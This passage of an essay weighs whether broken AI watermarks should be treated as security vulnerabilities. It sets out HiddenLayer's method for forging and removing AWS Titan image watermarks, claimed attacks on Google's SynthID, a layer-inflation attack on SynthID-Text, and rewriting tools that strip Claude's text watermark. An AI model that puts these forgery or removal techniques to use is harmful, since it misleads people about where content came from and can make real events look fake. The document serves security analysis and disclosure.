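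Anyone writing the missing crosswalk would also have to define its terms. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* lists removal, forgery and spoofing as separate attacks, but many researchers use "forgery" and "spoofing" interchangeably, and some also count piggyback edits as spoofing. A crosswalk that classified all spoofing as evasion would put the reversed warning in a category for detectors that give wrong answers, even though the detector in that case was correct.

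## Whether a broken watermark counts as a security vulnerability

A company that learns of a flaw in its software usually confirms it, rates its severity, fixes it and tells customers what to install. When someone defeats a watermark, the company can instead reply that no watermark is perfect. After researchers broke the watermark of Amazon's Titan image generator, Amazon chose to fix the flaw in 2024.

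### The Titan case

Amazon Web Services (AWS) watermarks the pictures that its Titan model makes or edits. It opened a watermark detector to customers in April 2024 and promised a confidence score that would help them judge a result "even if the original image has been modified" (AWS, 2024). The detector reports either no watermark or a watermark with low, medium or high confidence.

HiddenLayer's researchers broke the watermark using only the generator and the detector, without the key. They gave the generator, Titan, a real photograph and asked it to remove one man. Titan watermarked the whole edited picture, so they could isolate the watermark by comparing the two versions and add it to the original photograph. The detector then reported a watermark with high confidence, although Titan had not generated any part of the scene.

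Copying the mark to a different photograph was less reliable. The mark followed the outlines of objects, so the copy worked only if the second picture had few sharp edges or had them in similar places. But an attacker needed very little of the mark, since the detector usually recognised it in a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers also made the watermark undetectable in a generated picture of a dog and a bee without visibly changing the picture.

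AWS changed the system on 13 September 2024, about a month before HiddenLayer published its findings. In its statement, AWS says Titan now marks only the areas it has modified, so that nobody can extract the mark and apply it to other images. AWS does not mention removing the mark there, but the change should hinder that attack too, because removal also relied on Titan marking areas it had not edited. HiddenLayer says AWS fixed all the flaws but does not describe retesting them.

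The change may also help the photographer who erases a traffic cone from a picture of a flooded hospital, because Titan would now watermark only the area where the cone was. But if the detector still detects very small marks, it may report a watermark for the whole photograph, and AWS would have to show users where the mark is.

HiddenLayer concedes that nobody can take over a computer this way, but argues that attackers could exploit people's trust in the watermark to make a real tragedy look fake. That harm alone doesn't make the flaw a vulnerability, since an ordinary lie can do the same. A stronger reason to call it one is that AWS had promised a reliable detector, the detector returned a wrong result with high confidence, and AWS could fix the cause in its own code.

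### CVE numbers, severity scores and bug bounties

HiddenLayer's account of the Titan flaw has no severity score and no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed software flaw. AWS does issue CVE numbers for AI products. Its *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) covers a security plugin that might have let attackers obtain a customer's source code. In an earlier bulletin on two coding tools, AWS (2025) listed the affected versions, told customers to upgrade and thanked HiddenLayer and others for their help.

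Customers install the plugin and the coding tools themselves, so they need to know which versions to replace. Titan runs on AWS's servers, where AWS could change the code for everyone at once, and companies often don't issue CVE numbers for flaws they can fix this way. The contrast therefore doesn't show that AWS takes watermarks less seriously.

Analysts would have had trouble agreeing on a severity score. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The Titan forgery required an ordinary account and no help from a victim. It revealed no secrets and stopped no service, so its score depends on how the analyst rates the damage to integrity. The score is 0 out of 10 if the rating is none, 4.3 if it is low and 6.5 if it is high.

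CVSS defines integrity to include the trustworthiness of information, which supports a score above 0. An analyst who takes integrity to mean only that nobody altered AWS's data would give a score of 0. The base score doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so a forged watermark on a photograph of a cat would score the same as one on evidence of a war crime.

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has two entries that partly fit a broken watermark. CWE-345 covers software that does not sufficiently check where data came from or whether it is authentic, such as a detector that accepts a copied watermark. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that cannot handle inputs altered to mislead them, which fits watermark removal if one treats the detector as a classifier. But both entries describe mistakes in a product, and a detector that misses a completely rewritten essay may be working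 as its designers expected.

ATLAS includes case studies of research exercises as well as real attacks, so the Titan case would fit. MITRE does not appear to have published a case study about a defeated watermark.

AWS evidently accepted HiddenLayer's report under its vulnerability disclosure programme. The rules of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, can be harder to apply to broken watermarks. Google's 2023 criteria for its AI products covered inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, if an attacker could benefit. A forged watermark might qualify, but only if Google regarded the watermark detector as a security control.

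### Attacks on SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of invisible watermarks for images, audio, video and text. In April 2026 a developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered the image version. According to Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, he said people could strip the watermarks from generated images or insert them into other works. Google denied the claim.

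According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, the developer studied 200 plain black or white images from Google's Gemini and identified part of the hidden signal. He admitted that he had only confused the decoder until it stopped detecting the watermark, and had not erased it. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan denied that the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks.

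Punto Informatico takes the developer's admission as evidence of SynthID's strength. But a journalist who checks a picture still gets no clear answer, so the watermark has failed for that journalist. The leftover signal helps only if Google can build a detector that reads it. Khan's word "systematically" doesn't specify how often the tool works, but an independent test on a fixed set of pictures could measure this.

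OpenAI adopted SynthID for images on 19 May, announcing it in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) alongside C2PA records and a public checking tool. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July, and on 5 October it said it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union.

OpenAI warns that no detection method is foolproof, so its tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal. This prevents people from taking a missing watermark as proof that a picture is real. It does not protect a photographer whose genuine picture carries a forged OpenAI mark, because the tool would find a signal. OpenAI says only that the tool looks for signs that its products "processed" a file, which is a safer claim than saying they generated it.

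Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, so a flaw in its design could affect both companies, much as a flaw in a shared software library affects every program that uses it. A common identifier for the flaw would help the companies and outside researchers tell whether they were discussing the same problem. A stolen key might affect only one company, since OpenAI's tool looks specifically for SynthID marks from OpenAI.

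Researchers have also attacked the text version, SynthID-Text. It chooses words through a tournament, in which candidate words compete over several rounds and a secret key helps decide each winner. One detection method averages the scores of the chosen words over all the rounds. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that this average becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds increases. They also report an attack that exploits the weakness without access to the system's internals. A provider might be able to fix this by scoring the words differently, without replacing the tournament.

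### Removal tools for Claude's watermark

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would suit a sentence equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, a key and the preceding few words determine the choice, which still looks random to a reader. The mark is weaker in code and in text that Claude has only lightly proofread, because Claude has fewer free choices there.

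Developers released removal tools within days of the announcement. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the most popular, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, had more than 14,000 GitHub stars by 19 August. Stars measure interest rather than effectiveness, and Stanciuc notes that the tool does not guarantee that a watermark is gone.

SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that many of these tools delete metadata or hidden characters. That can't remove Claude's text watermark, which consists entirely of word choices. On 13 August SC Media reported that Meyer admitted his tool could not yet do the necessary rewriting. Six days later Stanciuc described a version that did. The Indian Express' *How developers are trying to remove Anthropic’s AI text watermarks* explains that this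 version uses another AI model to rewrite the text, so the method is likely to work only if that model adds no watermark of its own.

At the time, nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the watermark had been removed from a text, because Anthropic had not released a detector. Some developers may not have had any marked text to test. Stanciuc says the watermark began on 2 August, but Anthropic wrote on 14 August that "future Claude models" would have it and that older models would get it over the following months.

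Anthropic later let eligible regulators, journalists, researchers and other organisations apply for access to the detector, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. This allows independent tests without giving every developer of a removal tool a way to check whether the tool works. However, a student accused of using Claude may have no way to check the accusation.

Konrad Kollnig, a law and technology researcher at Maastricht University, told Business Insider that wider access would also help people build removal tools. unwire.hk's *Claude 剛推 AI 文字浮水印 即有人出開源工具破解 自己重新打字亦抹走痕跡* (2026) reports his comments and those of Thibaud Gloaguen, a researcher at ETH Zurich, who said there would always be a way to remove a watermark, for example by rewriting the whole text. Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but expects some of it to survive light editing.

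Meyer objects to the watermark for a different reason. He says it treats authorship as all or nothing, because the mark can appear whether Claude wrote a text or only helped edit it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic warned that proofreading, formatting or translation may be enough to trigger detection. Anthropic can only address this by ensuring that a positive result is reported only as a sign that Claude was probably involved, since making the watermark harder to remove wouldn't help.

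### A flaw in the code or a limit of the method

One way to distinguish a flaw from a limit is to ask whether the provider could stop the attack without breaking the watermark's other guarantees. AWS could do this by marking only the areas that Titan had edited. But Anthropic could not make its detector recognise a text after someone has replaced every word, because none of the original pattern would remain.

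| Reported weakness | Can the provider repair it? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Titan marked areas it had not edited | Yes, and AWS says it did | Treat it as a vulnerability |
| SynthID's image decoder gives up on some altered pictures | Unclear | Test the claim independently |
| The average score in SynthID-Text weakens with more rounds | Possibly, with another scoring rule | Warn every provider that uses the score |
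| Some older Claude models may lose the mark at non-default sampling settings | Unclear, though newer models have no such warning | List it as a known fault |
| A complete rewrite removes Claude's mark | No | State the limit beside the detector's result |

If a watermark disappears after five small edits, the provider has a vulnerability to fix, even though there is a mathematical argument that a patient attacker can remove any strong watermark. Similarly, anyone can eventually guess a password by trying every combination, and nobody reports that as a flaw. But if a mistake in the login page lets an attacker guess the password in ten minutes, the company needs to fix it.

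To apply this distinction, researchers need to know what the provider promised. Anthropic says light editing "probably" won't remove the watermark completely, which is too vague to test. A provider could instead promise that its detector will recognise 95% of watermarked 400-word texts after someone replaces a fifth of the words, while wrongly flagging no more than one human text in 100,000. A researcher whose attack broke this promise could file an ordinary bug report with a reproducible result.

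The rule for forgery should be stricter than the rule for removal. A provider that could sign its output but relies on easily copied marks has chosen weaker protection against forgery. It may have good reasons, but it should investigate every reported forgery. Piggyback edits, such as the reversed flood warning, usually exploit a limit of any robust detector.

Whether removing a watermark counts as a vulnerability also depends on whether the provider allows it. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that the invisible SynthID mark stays in place when users remove the visible one. Removing the visible mark doesn't break anything, because Google allows it. If the same button also deleted the SynthID mark by mistake, Google would have a bug even without an attacker.

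### Three ways to change the lists

OWASP could widen ML09, its entry on output integrity attacks, to include damage to watermarks and signed records. Developers already know the entry, and OWASP could revise the draft without using another of the list's ten places. A hospital concerned about altered diagnoses and an image generator's developer concerned about forged watermarks could then use the same heading. This option works best for a team that needs a reminder to protect an output and the evidence of its origin together.

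Broadening ML09 would make its boundary less clear. If the entry also covered a forged mark on a photograph that no model made, "output" would no longer describe what the team has to protect. A team might also encrypt its connections, record that it has dealt with ML09, and never test its watermark detector.

A separate entry on authenticity and provenance would avoid this confusion. It could cover forged, missing and misleading evidence of origin, and require separate tests for each. The case for it has grown stronger in 2026 because European law now requires generative AI providers to mark their output, so more companies will have to respond when a mark fails. A named entry would make one team responsible for handling those failures.

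But many companies that build on language models don't run a detector or sign their outputs, and for them the entry would displace a more useful one. It could also mislead companies that do, because people expect a security risk to have a fix. A team might spend months trying to make a text watermark survive paraphrasing when it should have changed the message that users see. The compilers would have to say which failures a provider can repair and which it can only disclose.

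The remaining option is to keep the lists separate, each with its own purpose, and publish a mapping between them. One record for the Titan forgery would then link watermark forgery to evasion in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, and to CWE-345. Researchers could add a new attack to the mapping without waiting for OWASP's next top ten. This is probably the quickest option, because OWASP, NIST and MITRE would not have to agree on what integrity means.

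The mapping would need maintenance, though, and its links could quickly become wrong because OWASP renumbers its entries. A developer who reads only the top ten would still not learn that watermarks can fail. A mapping also can't fill a gap that all the lists share. For example, none of them has a good entry for an AI image whose valid record omits its origin.

### Evidence that would decide between them

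The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor guide to whether broken watermarks deserve a separate entry, because databases of software flaws, including those OWASP used for its 2026 ranking, rarely record what happens to content after publication. Newsrooms, schools and social networks could provide better evidence by counting the decisions they had to reverse after a watermark or signed record misled them. A separate entry would be easier to justify if forged marks caused a substantial share of these mistakes, but if most came from records that websites had deleted, it would mainly be up to those websites to fix the problem.

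Providers could publish how they resolved each report of a defeated watermark. If AWS, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 100 such reports and changed their code in response to 60, watermark failures would look much like other vulnerabilities, and CVE numbers and severity scores would be useful for at least some of them. If the companies instead closed 95 of the reports as known limits, a clear public description of those limits would help more people than another entry in a vulnerability list.

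The three options also imply different behavior by security teams, which researchers could test by giving several groups of analysts the same 20 incidents. One group would use a widened ML09, another a new provenance entry, and a third a mapping. The best option would be the one whose analysts most often agreed on the classification and chose a control that worked. Some incidents should involve ordinary tampering, such as an altered diagnosis, to show whether a broader category makes analysts worse at handling it.

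Testing detectors would show how often a supposed limit is a fixable flaw. An independent laboratory with access to several detectors could measure how much editing, time and money each removal takes, and repeat the measurements after every repair. If removal became harder and stayed that way, treating defeats as vulnerabilities would be worth the effort. If a slightly different attack succeeded within days of each repair, providers would do better to warn users than to announce another fix.
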